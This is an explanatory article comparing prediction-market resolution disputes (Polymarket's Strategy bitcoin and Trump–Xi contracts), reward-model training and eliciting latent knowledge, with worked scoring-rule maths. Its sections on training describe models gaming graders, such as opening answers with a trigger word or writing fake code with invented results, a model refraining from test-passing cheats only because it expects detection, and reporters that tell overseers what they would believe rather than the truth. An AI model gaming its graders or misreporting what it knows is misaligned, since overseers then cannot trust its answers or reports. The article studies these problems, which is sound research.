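# Predicting the judge instead of the truth in forecasting, reward-based training and eliciting latent knowledge

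## What does it mean to predict the judge instead of the truth?

Forecasters, AI models in training and question-answering systems are usually scored according to a judge's verdict. The judge may be a person, a voting body or a program. Predicting the judge means giving the answer one expects the judge to endorse, whether or not one believes it. It arises in prediction markets, in the training of models on human ratings, and in a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

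Between May 26 and May 31, 2026, the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for roughly $2.5 million, and it disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1. Traders on Polymarket, a website for betting on events, had bet on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Polymarket settled the bet as "No", and 98.6% of the voting power in the final review supported that outcome, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

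The sale happened before the deadline but was announced after it. Traders on the "Yes" side said the question concerned the sale. Those on the other side said that nobody had public confirmation in time, and Polymarket agreed with them in a note it added to the market's page on June 1. Whichever reading was fairer, any trader who knew about the sale on May 30, bet on it and held the position lost the stake, while a trader who had no view about Strategy but a good idea of how the voters would read the rules made money.

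Whenever a judge's verdict determines the score, a forecaster or model can try to predict either the truth or the verdict. Most verdicts are right, because most questions are easy and most judges are competent, so both strategies score well and about equally. On the questions the judge gets wrong, predicting the verdict scores higher.

### The three settings

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, commonly $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who gives the event an 80% chance expects a share to be worth 80 cents, so they buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Sellers who think the price is too high push it down. The price settles where buying and selling roughly balance, which is why people read 70 cents as a 70% probability. A resolver then declares what happened by applying the question's written resolution criteria. On Polymarket,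 disputed questions go to holders of a crypto token called UMA. According to DL News, they vote in secret, and those in the minority pay a financial penalty, which is meant to discourage votes for obvious untruths.

Other forecasting platforms have no trading and score each forecast with a formula. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets an expected score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by reporting either 90% or 50%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. But the formula uses the resolver's verdict as the outcome, so the best report is the forecaster's probability for that verdict.

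Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model on tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward computed from the robot's sensors may go up without the table getting any cleaner, so developers instead ask human raters to choose the better of two outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these choices so that it assigns higher scores to the outputs people prefer. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one output to the other. The model being trained, called the policy, produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards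 those that scored well.

Raters see only a small share of what the policy produces. The reward model, which is designed to model the judge, scores the rest in their place. Developers also use automated graders, such as a program that runs tests on code or another language model that marks answers against a rubric. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the purpose of such methods as creating agents that behave as their user intends. A rater's approval is sometimes poor evidence of the user's intentions, but the training algorithm has access to nothing else.

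The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) arises when a model represents things about the world that its overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in a technical report and ran a contest for solutions; *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains both plainly. Suppose a model that trades shares for its owner buys one because it has inferred from various signs that two companies' executives are discussing a merger. The owner sees the purchase but not the inference. Developers can add a second output to the network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions using whatever the network has already worked out. They have to train it on questions that people can answer, with a human labeller judging the answers. They hope the reporter will learn to translate what the network represents into human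 terms, but it may instead learn to give the answer that a person with the same evidence would believe, which scores just as well on every question the labeller got right.

When researchers say in this context that a model "knows" or "believes" something, they mean that the network represents that information and uses it in its task. Whether a given network has such clearly defined knowledge or beliefs is an empirical question, and the comparison with a human trader is loosest here.

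The settings also differ in how often anyone finds out that the verdict was wrong. Strategy's filing came one day late, and anyone could then compare it with the payout. A rater who approves a subtly mistaken answer may never learn of the mistake, though an expert with more time could find it. ELK is about cases where no available person could find the mistake.

### Predicting, persuading, tampering and plain error

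A forecaster or model that predicts the judge takes the judge's habits, blind spots and reading of the rules as given, without trying to change them, and gives the answer the judge is likely to accept. For example, a trader might have read Strategy's filing on June 1, concluded that the sale had happened in time, and still bought "No" because they expected the judge to rule that way.

Persuading the judge means changing the verdict by changing what the judge thinks. It need not be dishonest. One "Yes" trader, for example, argued openly by sending Polymarket a formal notice of dispute and demand for review. Persuasion can also mislead, as when a model adds confident detail to a wrong answer so that a rater marks it correct. *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for training models safely, assigns prediction and persuasion to different models. One model is trained to predict what a human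 will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The other writes text meant to move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction. Ordinary RLHF doesn't separate the two. The rater reads the policy's own output, so the policy can get a high rating by matching the rater's existing opinions or by changing them, and the rating doesn't show which happened.

Tampering changes the evidence the judge sees, but not how the judge reasons about it. Polymarket runs five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin, which settle on a price feed's reading at the end of each window. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on research into about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the final seconds before settlement, followed by sharp price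 reversals, as one would expect if traders with large positions were nudging the price just before the reading. This is a slightly imperfect example of tampering, since the bet was about the price and the price really did move. The standard ELK example is clearer. A thief tapes a photo of a diamond over the lens of the camera guarding it, and the person watching the screen believes the diamond is still there.

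The distinction matters because fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. The ELK essay mentions two obvious fixes for the taped photo: a 3D model of the whole room for the raters and a very good security expert for the camera. Both make tampering harder, but they don't help when the judge misreads an accurate picture, and that misreading is enough to make a model that predicts the judge give a wrong answer.

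Sincere error is also different, because the forecaster or model reports what it believes, but the belief is false. Plenty of people holding "No" in late May presumably thought that Strategy had not sold. They were wrong, and Polymarket paid them on the same terms as anyone who had bought "No" after studying the voters. The trades look identical from outside, but if the judge were different and everything else about the case stayed the same, only the judge-predictor's answer would change.

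A false answer from a model is similarly ambiguous. In an imagined example from the ELK essay, someone asks an advanced language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it replies that you will have seven years of bad luck. Asked directly whether that is true, the same model might well call it a superstition. If so, it gave the first answer because such texts usually continue that way, not because it didn't know better. The example doesn't involve a judge, but it shows why a wrong answer alone is weak evidence about what a model represents.

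### Where the comparison comes from

A comment on a 2017 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson draws the link between markets and model training. The post, *Markets That Explain, Via Markets To Pick A Best*, asks how a prediction market could produce explanations as well as prices, and proposes a general method for picking the best item from a pile. People submit candidate explanations and compete for a prize, while traders buy and sell assets that pay $1 if a given candidate wins. At a random moment near the end, the organisers draw two candidates, each with a probability equal to its price, and show them to an expensive, trustworthy judge, who picks the better one. (A further step deals with submissions that copy earlier ones.) Because the judge makes only one comparison, the rest of the sorting depends on traders' guesses about what the judge would choose.

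A commenter remarked that Hanson's proposal was quite similar to "our approach for RL from human preferences", apart from the check for copying. The word "our" suggests that the commenter co-wrote the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It was most likely Paul Christiano himself, since he and Hanson were arguing about AI at the time. Overcoming Bias' *Sitemap* for 2017 lists a "Reply to Christiano on AI Risk" two entries away from the post. Hanson's judge compares two items, as a rater does. The market price is a running estimate of what the judge will prefer, like the output of a reward model, and the people submitting explanations correspond to the policy.

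In both designs, predicting the judge is something the designers want. The problem arises when people treat the prediction as if it were about the world. Another reader raised this problem with Hanson's mechanism, objecting that it would find the most satisfying explanation rather than the most accurate one. Someone replied that the explanations people give each other already have this defect. That is true, but a cash prize for satisfying explanations would presumably produce more of them. The first commenter was concerned instead that the mechanism assumes a judge who can be trusted to compare two explanations, when in the long run one would want answers to questions that no trusted judge can settle. ELK later took up a problem of that kind.

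Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, made the comparison systematic by sorting the platforms' faults into two groups with counterparts in AI. In a reward specification problem, forecasters honestly maximise their score, but the result still isn't what the platform's operators wanted. For example, a contest that ranks forecasters against each other gives them a reason to withhold useful information. In a principal-agent problem, forecasters stop reporting their true probabilities.

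Their most striking example is Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so each day's forecast counted for more if the question resolved early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves "No". If the event happens, the opening forecast determines the entire score. If it does not, the opening forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by opening with 74%. Sempere and Lawsen proposed weighting those two weeks equally in both cases, which makes 10% the best opening forecast. The company behind the site told them that it already knew of the flaw and that its in-house platform used a proper scoring rule.

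Sempere and Lawsen noted that the analogy is limited because platforms do not train human forecasters from scratch. Forecasters are "merely repurposed or incentivized". People already have beliefs, habits and some attachment to honesty when they join, and can decline to exploit a bad formula. Sempere and Lawsen observed that the communities on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and Good Judgment Open frowned on chasing points at other forecasters' expense. A model's dispositions come largely from the training itself, so it may have no comparable habits or values to keep it from exploiting the formula.

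The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a bad incentive can distort forecasts without anyone choosing to exploit it. Sempere and Lawsen described two ways this can happen. People who happen to forecast in the rewarded way rise to the top, and people learn from the scores they receive. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, they thought the crowd's early probabilities were too high, which is broadly what the flawed formula would encourage, but they did not think anyone had done this deliberately. Training also shapes a model through selection and feedback.

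In the Good Judgment Open case, the resolver's verdict is correct but the scoring formula is flawed, as in most of the problems Sempere and Lawsen catalogued. A proper scoring rule fixes that kind of flaw. It would not have helped the "Yes" traders in the Strategy market, where the payment formula was sound and the dispute was over the verdict.

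## Why does a score set by a judge reward a model of the judge?

A forecaster sees evidence x about a yes/no question and reports a probability p. Y is the true answer and V is the judge's verdict, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster's probability that the true answer is yes is q = P(Y = 1 | x), and their probability that the judge will rule yes is r = P(V = 1 | x).

Under the Brier score, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the judge rules yes and p² if the judge rules no. They expect a yes verdict with probability r and a no verdict with probability 1 − r, so their expected loss is

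r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The forecaster's report, p, does not affect r(1 − r), which is larger when the verdict is harder to predict. The other term, (p − r)², is zero when p = r and positive otherwise, so the best report is r. The probability of the truth, q, appears in neither term, and reporting it adds (q − r)² to the expected penalty.

The best report is also r under any other proper scoring rule. A market share that pays $1 on a yes verdict is worth r dollars to a trader, whatever q is.

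The derivation assumes that the report affects neither the verdict nor the event. This is only roughly true of markets. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a prominent price can change the outcome it forecasts, for instance when donors abandon a candidate whose odds have dropped. The assumption is often false in RLHF, where the model's answer can persuade the rater, so r changes with p.

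### How large the penalty for honesty can be

Let a be the chance that the judge rules yes when the true answer is no, and b the chance that the judge rules no when the true answer is yes. A yes verdict comes either from a true yes that the judge accepts or from a true no that the judge gets wrong, so

r = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this formula for the general case in which a and b vary from question to question.

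Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure of yes. The judge wrongly accepts 5% of false claims but wrongly rejects 40% of true ones, perhaps because the written criteria require proof that often isn't available. Then r = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545. Reporting 0.545 gives an expected penalty of 0.248. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.355², or 0.126, for a total of 0.374. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and reports 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.250, which is much lower than that of the expert who honestly reports 0.9.

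A model that has to answer with a plain yes or no scores best by saying yes whenever r is above one half, so in this example the honest answer and the best-scoring answer are both yes. If b goes above 0.45, r falls below one half and the best-scoring answer becomes no, although the model is still 90% sure that yes is true. Small differences between q and r don't change the model's answer, but larger ones lead it to give outright false answers.

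### Random error and quirks

If the platform's operator knows a and b, and they are the same for every question, the damage is reversible. The operator can take a report of r and solve for q:

q = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example this gives 0.495 / 0.55 = 0.9. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, build the same correction into the score itself, so that forecasters do best by reporting q. Their formula combines the loss under the actual verdict with the loss under the opposite one, using weights set by a and b. In the example, a forecaster who reports 0.9 gets a loss of −0.57 if the judge rules yes and 0.88 if the judge rules no. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.09, the same as it would be with an infallible judge.

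The correction makes the score depend more on luck. The two possible losses now differ by 1.45, compared with 0.80 under the ordinary Brier score, and the gap grows without limit as a + b approaches 1. When a + b equals 1, the judge rules yes equally often whether the claim is true or false, so no correction can extract information from the verdict.

The operator does need to know the error rates, because r = 0.545 could come from a 90% event assessed by the judge described above or a 54.5% event assessed by a perfect judge. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) makes the general argument for rates that are constant but unknown.

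The problem is worse when errors depend on features of the case, as a judge's quirks do. A judge might reliably reject sales disclosed after the deadline, or approve answers that sound confident. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives two patterns of error that produce identical labels. With its error rate of one third, suppose a judge rules yes on half of the cases of some type. This could happen if 75% of the claims are true and the judge wrongly rejects a third of the true ones but never accepts a false one. It could also happen if only 25% are true and the judge wrongly accepts a third of the false ones but never rejects a true one.

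The formula for q still holds for each type of case, but the operator would need a separate a and b for every type, and can only measure them on cases where somebody knows the truth. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proved that when the error rate of labels varies from case to case, the unavoidable error from learning on them is proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. It concluded that the learner needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

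Menon and colleagues showed that if the judge is equally likely to err in both directions on any given case, and errs less than half the time, then r is above one half exactly when q is. An operator who only wants to know which answer is more likely can therefore trust the reports. But an operator who wants to act only when q exceeds 90% also needs to know the judge's error rate, because that threshold corresponds to r = 0.86 on cases where the judge errs 5% of the time and r = 0.74 where the judge errs 20% of the time. A report of 0.80 is above the threshold on the second kind of case but not the first, and the operator may not know which kind it is.

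Modelling the judge also improves a forecaster's score far more when the judge has quirks than when its errors are random. Suppose a forecaster always knows the truth and the judge is wrong 4% of the time. If the errors are random, the forecaster's best strategy is to lower its confidence in the true answer from 100% to 96% on every question, which reduces the average penalty by 0.04², or 0.0016. If instead all the errors fall on a recognisable 5% of questions, where the judge is wrong 80% of the time, the forecaster can lower its confidence to 20% on just those questions. This reduces the penalty by 0.8², or 0.64, on each of them, and by 0.032 on average across all questions. The judge's overall error rate is the same in both cases, but modelling the judge improves the score twenty times as much in the second.

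When a grader's errors are random, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference, 1 − a − b, also appears in the correction above. While it is positive, training still pushes towards correct answers, but more weakly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and found, consistent with this, that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the grader flipped its rewards on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

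Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random errors and quirks in a grader. They trained models on sums with decimals, where a program can check every answer, and planted faults in the grader. Random errors delayed learning. So did a grader that rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid that format. A grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did more harm. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling code, followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

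Egashira and colleagues found that the grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this. A very rare error can ruin a run if the model can learn to trigger it. None of these models needed a concept of a grader, since training reinforced whatever the grader accepted. Natural graders have many quirks that training can reinforce. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so b was far from constant.

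### When every verdict is right

If the judge is right on every scored case, V equals Y and r equals q, so honest reporting and predicting the judge earn the same score. The scores then cannot show which strategy a forecaster or model has adopted. They also cannot select for either strategy, so something other than the scores must determine which one is adopted.

In machine learning, different goals often earn the same reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. A model can similarly learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the intended task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that merely passes the tests, and doesn't only because it predicts that a grader would notice.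 On that task, its behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of a model whose goal was just to write working code.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe two kinds of reporter that training could produce. A direct translator translates the network's own beliefs, while a human simulator answers as a person with the same evidence would. If the human labellers never make a mistake, the two have identical loss on the training data. The training algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well, then determines which one it produces.

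One labelling mistake is enough to break the tie. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions, and in one of them a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake that fools the labeller. Both reporters match the other 9,999 labels. On this one, the human simulator matches the label by saying that the diamond is there, so it has no loss. The direct translator says that the diamond is gone and takes a Brier loss of 1, or 0.0001 averaged over the whole set. That is the only difference between the reporters in the data, and it favours the human simulator even though its answer is false.

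Whether so small a difference determines which reporter training produces depends on how strong the inductive bias is. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the direct translator and updates on the labels by Bayes' rule. If the human simulator gives a mistaken label a 99% probability and the direct translator gives it 1%, that label divides the odds by 99. After one mistake the odds still favour the direct translator by about 10 to 1, but after a second they favour the human simulator by about 10 to 1. Real training is less tidy, but the example shows why a few bad labels can outweigh thousands of good ones, which both reporters predict equally well.

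A labeller's mistake favours a human simulator over a direct translator only if it is predictable. If the labeller's finger slips, the human simulator can't predict the error any better than the direct translator can, and both lose the same amount. Christiano and colleagues think systematic error has to be close to zero. They call the amount that training can tolerate the "margin of error", and estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

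They still thought bad labels were the easier part of the problem. Developers could, for example, penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or find and recheck the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. But correcting the labels only makes an honest reporter and the human simulator score equally well again, so training might still produce the human simulator.

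### The cost of modelling a judge

The discussion so far has assumed that neither strategy takes any effort. In practice, forecasters spend time on research, and networks have limited capacity and computation, so it matters which strategy takes less effort and what that effort achieves.

When the judge is good, the best way to predict the verdict is usually to find out the truth. As the judge gets worse, this stops being a good use of time. In the worked example, a forecaster who learned the true answer for certain would still not know the verdict, and their expected loss would fall by only 0.027. Learning the verdict in advance would remove the whole expected loss of 0.248. With a perfect judge, learning the true answer would reduce the expected loss by 0.09. A forecaster with limited time in the worked example would therefore probably do better to read the judge's earlier decisions than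 to research the question.

Knowledge of a judge is also reusable. A trader who has studied one resolver can apply the lessons to every question that resolver settles, while research on a bitcoin sale doesn't help with a question about an election. Something similar may hold in training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward on particular tasks. In the model, reasoning about reward is more likely to become dominant when tasks are more varied, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

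In ELK, either the translator or the human simulator could need less computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the network has already inferred what is happening, so translating may be the most natural way for it to answer. But the computation needed to translate can grow with the network's model of the world. In one of their toy cases, the network represents the world as a grid of cells, and a translator looking for a diamond has to check every cell in a pattern. The human simulator represents the world as a few large objects, as people do, and its computation grows more slowly. If the network's model is detailed enough, a training method that penalised long computations could select the human simulator.

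Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model more inclined to please its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for such a shift in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found none.

### How the settings differ

The algebra is the same for a trader, a chatbot and a reporter, but the available remedies depend on the setting. For the correction for error rates, Liu and Chen show how to estimate a and b without knowing any true answers, from how often several people's reports on the same question agree. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using this approach to score forecasts when the truth is unavailable. The approach requires several reporters whose errors are independent given the true answer. Traders with separate sources might come close to meeting this condition, but copies of one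 model trained on the same verdicts presumably would not.

It also matters whether the judge's score is used to pay a trader or to train a model. A trader can read the rules and bet on a kind of verdict that no judge has ever given, but reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model has already tried. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model could keep trying a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the switch was rare enough in its earlier data, training cut the model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Training therefore can't teach a model to exploit a quirk of the judge that the model never triggers, whereas a trader could still exploit it. On the other hand, a trader can decide to be honest even if it loses them money, while a model's inclination to give up reward for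 honesty is itself a product of the training.

| Feature | Prediction markets | Training on ratings and grades | ELK | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the truth ever arrive? | Usually, though sometimes after the payout | Sometimes, if an expert spends longer on the answer | Not for the questions that matter most | Auditing the judge and correcting scores later |
| Are there several informed reporters? | Yes, often with separate sources | Rarely; copies of a model share their errors | Usually one, attached to one network | Scoring reports against each other |
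| Can anyone read the reporter's internals? | No | Yes, but interpreting them is hard | Yes, but interpreting them is hard | Looking for beliefs that differ from the answers |
| Can anyone vary the judge? | Seldom once trading has begun | Yes, and cheaply with automated graders | Partly; labellers can have more or less help, but all miss some facts | Testing whether answers follow the judge |
| Is the reporter paid or shaped by training? | Paid | Shaped by training | Shaped by training | Whether to change the payment or the training process |

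## When do prediction-market traders bet on the resolver?

A prediction-market share pays according to the resolver's verdict, so its price always includes a forecast of that verdict. For most questions, such as who won a football match, traders don't need to study the resolver to predict the ruling. They do when an event happens in a way the resolution criteria don't clearly cover, or when everyone knows the facts and only the verdict is missing. What they study then depends on who the resolver is.

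### Who resolves

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, anyone can write a question, and its author decides the answer. The founders listed this as one of the main differences from rival sites when they announced the site. Moderators can resolve an abandoned question if the answer is obvious, but Manifold also wants them to preserve authors' control over their questions.

Metaculus tells question writers that only its administrators can resolve questions, and it generally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, also resolves its own markets, according to the Barron's investigation *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the exchange tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every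 possible scenario.

Polymarket's procedure has more steps. Polymarket describes them in its documentation:

1. When the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose a verdict by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone else then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the verdict stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal, which others can dispute in turn.
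4. After a second dispute, the question goes to holders of the UMA token. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed question takes four to six days to resolve, and trading continues throughout. Polymarket can add a note of "additional context" to a question after trading has begun. Under its rules, the note can't change the question's fundamental intent, and UMA voters should take the note into account.

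### Researching the author of a vague question

Petrov Day is the anniversary of a Soviet officer's decision to treat a missile warning as a false alarm. The web forum LessWrong marks it with a button that takes down the site's front page. In 2022 a Manifold user asked traders what percentage of the day would pass before someone pressed it. The page went down a couple of hours into the day, while the market was still at about 20%, so anyone who noticed could apparently profit by betting on 10% or less. But a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button, and the market's organiser decided this press didn't count. The price rose to about 30%. The organiser later cancelled the market and returned everyone's stakes.

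A critic who works in finance concluded from this that if people can see what happened and still can't tell how a question should resolve, traders are trading on their knowledge of the resolution process. Prices then reflect that process instead of the world. The critic also cited a Manifold question about whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022, arguing that a hedge fund with serious money at stake, deciding between 5% and 10%, would mainly research how sympathetic the question's author had previously been to Russia or Ukraine.

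As an invented example, suppose traders see a 4% chance of an attack that nobody could deny and a 10% chance of a murky incident that each side blames on the other. If the author would count a murky incident as "Yes" with probability c, a "Yes" share is worth 0.04 + 0.10c dollars. That is 5 cents if c is 0.1 and 10 cents if c is 0.6, so the whole difference could come from opinions about the author. The critic overstated the point slightly, because the 4% and the 10% are still estimates about the war. But someone who sees only the price can't tell how much of it comes from those estimates and how much from opinions about the author.

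The creator of one such question went further, commenting that they might resolve it at 33% if they saw a two-thirds chance that an attack was a false flag. A share would then pay out the creator's own probability, so traders would be forecasting that probability.

One Manifold engineer agreed with critics that letting people ask about anything would produce many badly specified questions. The engineer thought an author's subjective judgement worked well for bets among friends but badly for questions with a larger audience, and suggested reputation scores for authors or a way to delegate the verdict. Others defended the design, arguing that careful review discourages people from asking questions at all. They would accept many rough markets alongside a few precise ones. One commenter added that detailed rules are also risky because what they test can differ from the question people care about,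 as traders in a Kalshi contract on student-debt relief discovered.

One trader suggested simply asking the author how they would rule in a hypothetical case, and usually found this more profitable than trying to guess the author's thinking. Someone objected that a public answer informs everyone, so a correct private guess is worth more. The trader replied that they sometimes bet on their guess, asked the question, and then bet again when notified of the author's answer, before the price had adjusted. Asking does make the question clearer for everybody, but both bets were still on how the author would rule.

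### Why UMA's voters predict one another

On Polymarket, the UMA token holders who settle disputes have to forecast how the others will vote. According to UMA's *FAQs*, holders have voting power in proportion to the tokens they have staked, or locked up in the voting system. A verdict needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens; otherwise the vote goes to another round. Holders who vote for the losing side, or don't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning side. OpenZeppelin (2022), which audited the system, said this was meant to encourage people to take part and get the result right, but UMA defines the correct vote as the one the majority chose.

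Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $10,000 and thinks there is an 80% chance that "No" will win. The expected penalty is $8 for voting "Yes" and $2 for voting "No". This calculation doesn't include the voter's own reading of the rules, just as the forecaster's expected loss didn't depend on the probability of the truth.

The penalty for one vote is small, but it adds up for a voter who regularly disagrees with the others. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. A holder who missed or lost every vote would have forfeited about 30% of their stake that month.

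UMA defends this design with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York without communicating will often both choose Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. UMA argues that the truth is the natural focal point for well-informed voters who can't coordinate, and it keeps ballots encrypted until voting closes so that voters can't copy each other.

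Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, makes two objections. The first is that parties seldom dispute an obvious answer, so the questions that reach a vote are the ones least likely to have a focal point. This is only partly right, since UMA says that many disputes arise because someone proposed a verdict too early, which voters can easily check. The second is that voters may converge on a shared prejudice or misreading, so the result can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong". This objection is harder to answer, because the penalty encourages voters to give whatever answer they expect from each other. UMA's own practice gives it some support. When holders vote on how to run UMA itself, the minority pays no penalty, which UMA says lets people vote according to their personal opinions.

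Encryption also doesn't stop voters from telling each other how they will vote, or from reading the same note from Polymarket.

### The Strategy contract

The contract on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by May 31, 2026, belonged to a series with different deadlines. Each paid out on "Yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title. The contracts were to be resolved mainly using information from Strategy and the public record of bitcoin transactions, with credible news reports as a backup. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, published a detailed account of the dispute. Galaxy held "Yes" shares, so its opinions call for more caution than its account of the price.

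A "Yes" share cost about 10 cents before Strategy's June 1 filing revealed the sale, and about 80 cents soon afterwards. One trader bought roughly 700,000 shares at around 76 cents each, believing it was free money. At 1 p.m. Polymarket added its note, which ended: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell below 1 cent within seconds.

Nothing new about the sale emerged between the last two prices. Hardly anyone who had seen the filing doubted that Strategy had sold in May, so if the question was about the sale, the probability of the truth, q, was close to 1. The price followed r, the probability of a "Yes" verdict, which traders put at around 0.8 and then at almost zero. The buyer at 76 cents appears to have mistaken q for r. They paid about $532,000 to gain at most $168,000, which was a good bet only if r was above 0.76.

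The "Yes" side argued that the rules didn't require an announcement by the deadline, and that Strategy, the primary source, had dated the sale to May. Galaxy accepted that someone could argue for "No" in good faith by saying that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at the cutoff, but pointed out that the original rules contained no such condition. The "Yes" reading fits the original text better, though a platform does need to stop waiting for evidence at some point, and a disclosure a year later would be a harder case. Polymarket could have written a deadline for confirmation into the rules before anyone traded.

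Strategy's sale also led the contracts in the series with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 to resolve as "Yes" without a dispute, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). This shows that nobody was seriously contesting the sale itself. It leaves open which reading of the May contract was right, because the sale and the filing both came before the later deadlines.

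After two proposals of "No" were disputed, the question went to UMA's voters, and "No" won 98.6% of the vote. Voters could have produced that result either because they agreed with Polymarket or because they expected each other to follow it. Some defended "No" on the merits, arguing on Discord that the announcement came too late, as Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports. But according to Galaxy, UMA voters treat Polymarket's notes as binding and have never overturned one. A voter who knew this history would have expected "No" to win and had a financial reason to vote for it, even if they thought "Yes" was correct. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, predicted before the vote ended that voters would have to ratify the outcome even if they found it ridiculous, The Block reported.

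If Galaxy is right about the voters, Polymarket's staff were in practice the resolver, even though the company formally leaves the decision to UMA. A trader on June 1 needed to predict whether the staff would add a note and what they would write in it. Some traders apparently thought the voters might go against the note, since The Defiant reported a price of 12 cents for "Yes" while the vote was pending.

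### When the facts are public and the wording is not clear

The same thing happened, at first in the opposite direction, with a contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report calls between the two, never confirmed one. As Devor describes, the price of "Yes" climbed to 96.5% on the evening of March 29 without any news of a conversation. A UMA voter with roughly 10% of the voting power seems to have moved the price by announcing on Discord that they were voting "Yes". Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price collapsed, and the contract resolved as "No".

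Anyone who read the 96.5% as the probability of a phone call would have been badly misled, because traders were reacting to a voter and later to Polymarket's staff. Unlike in the Strategy case, the truth was uncertain, so the final verdict may well have been correct.

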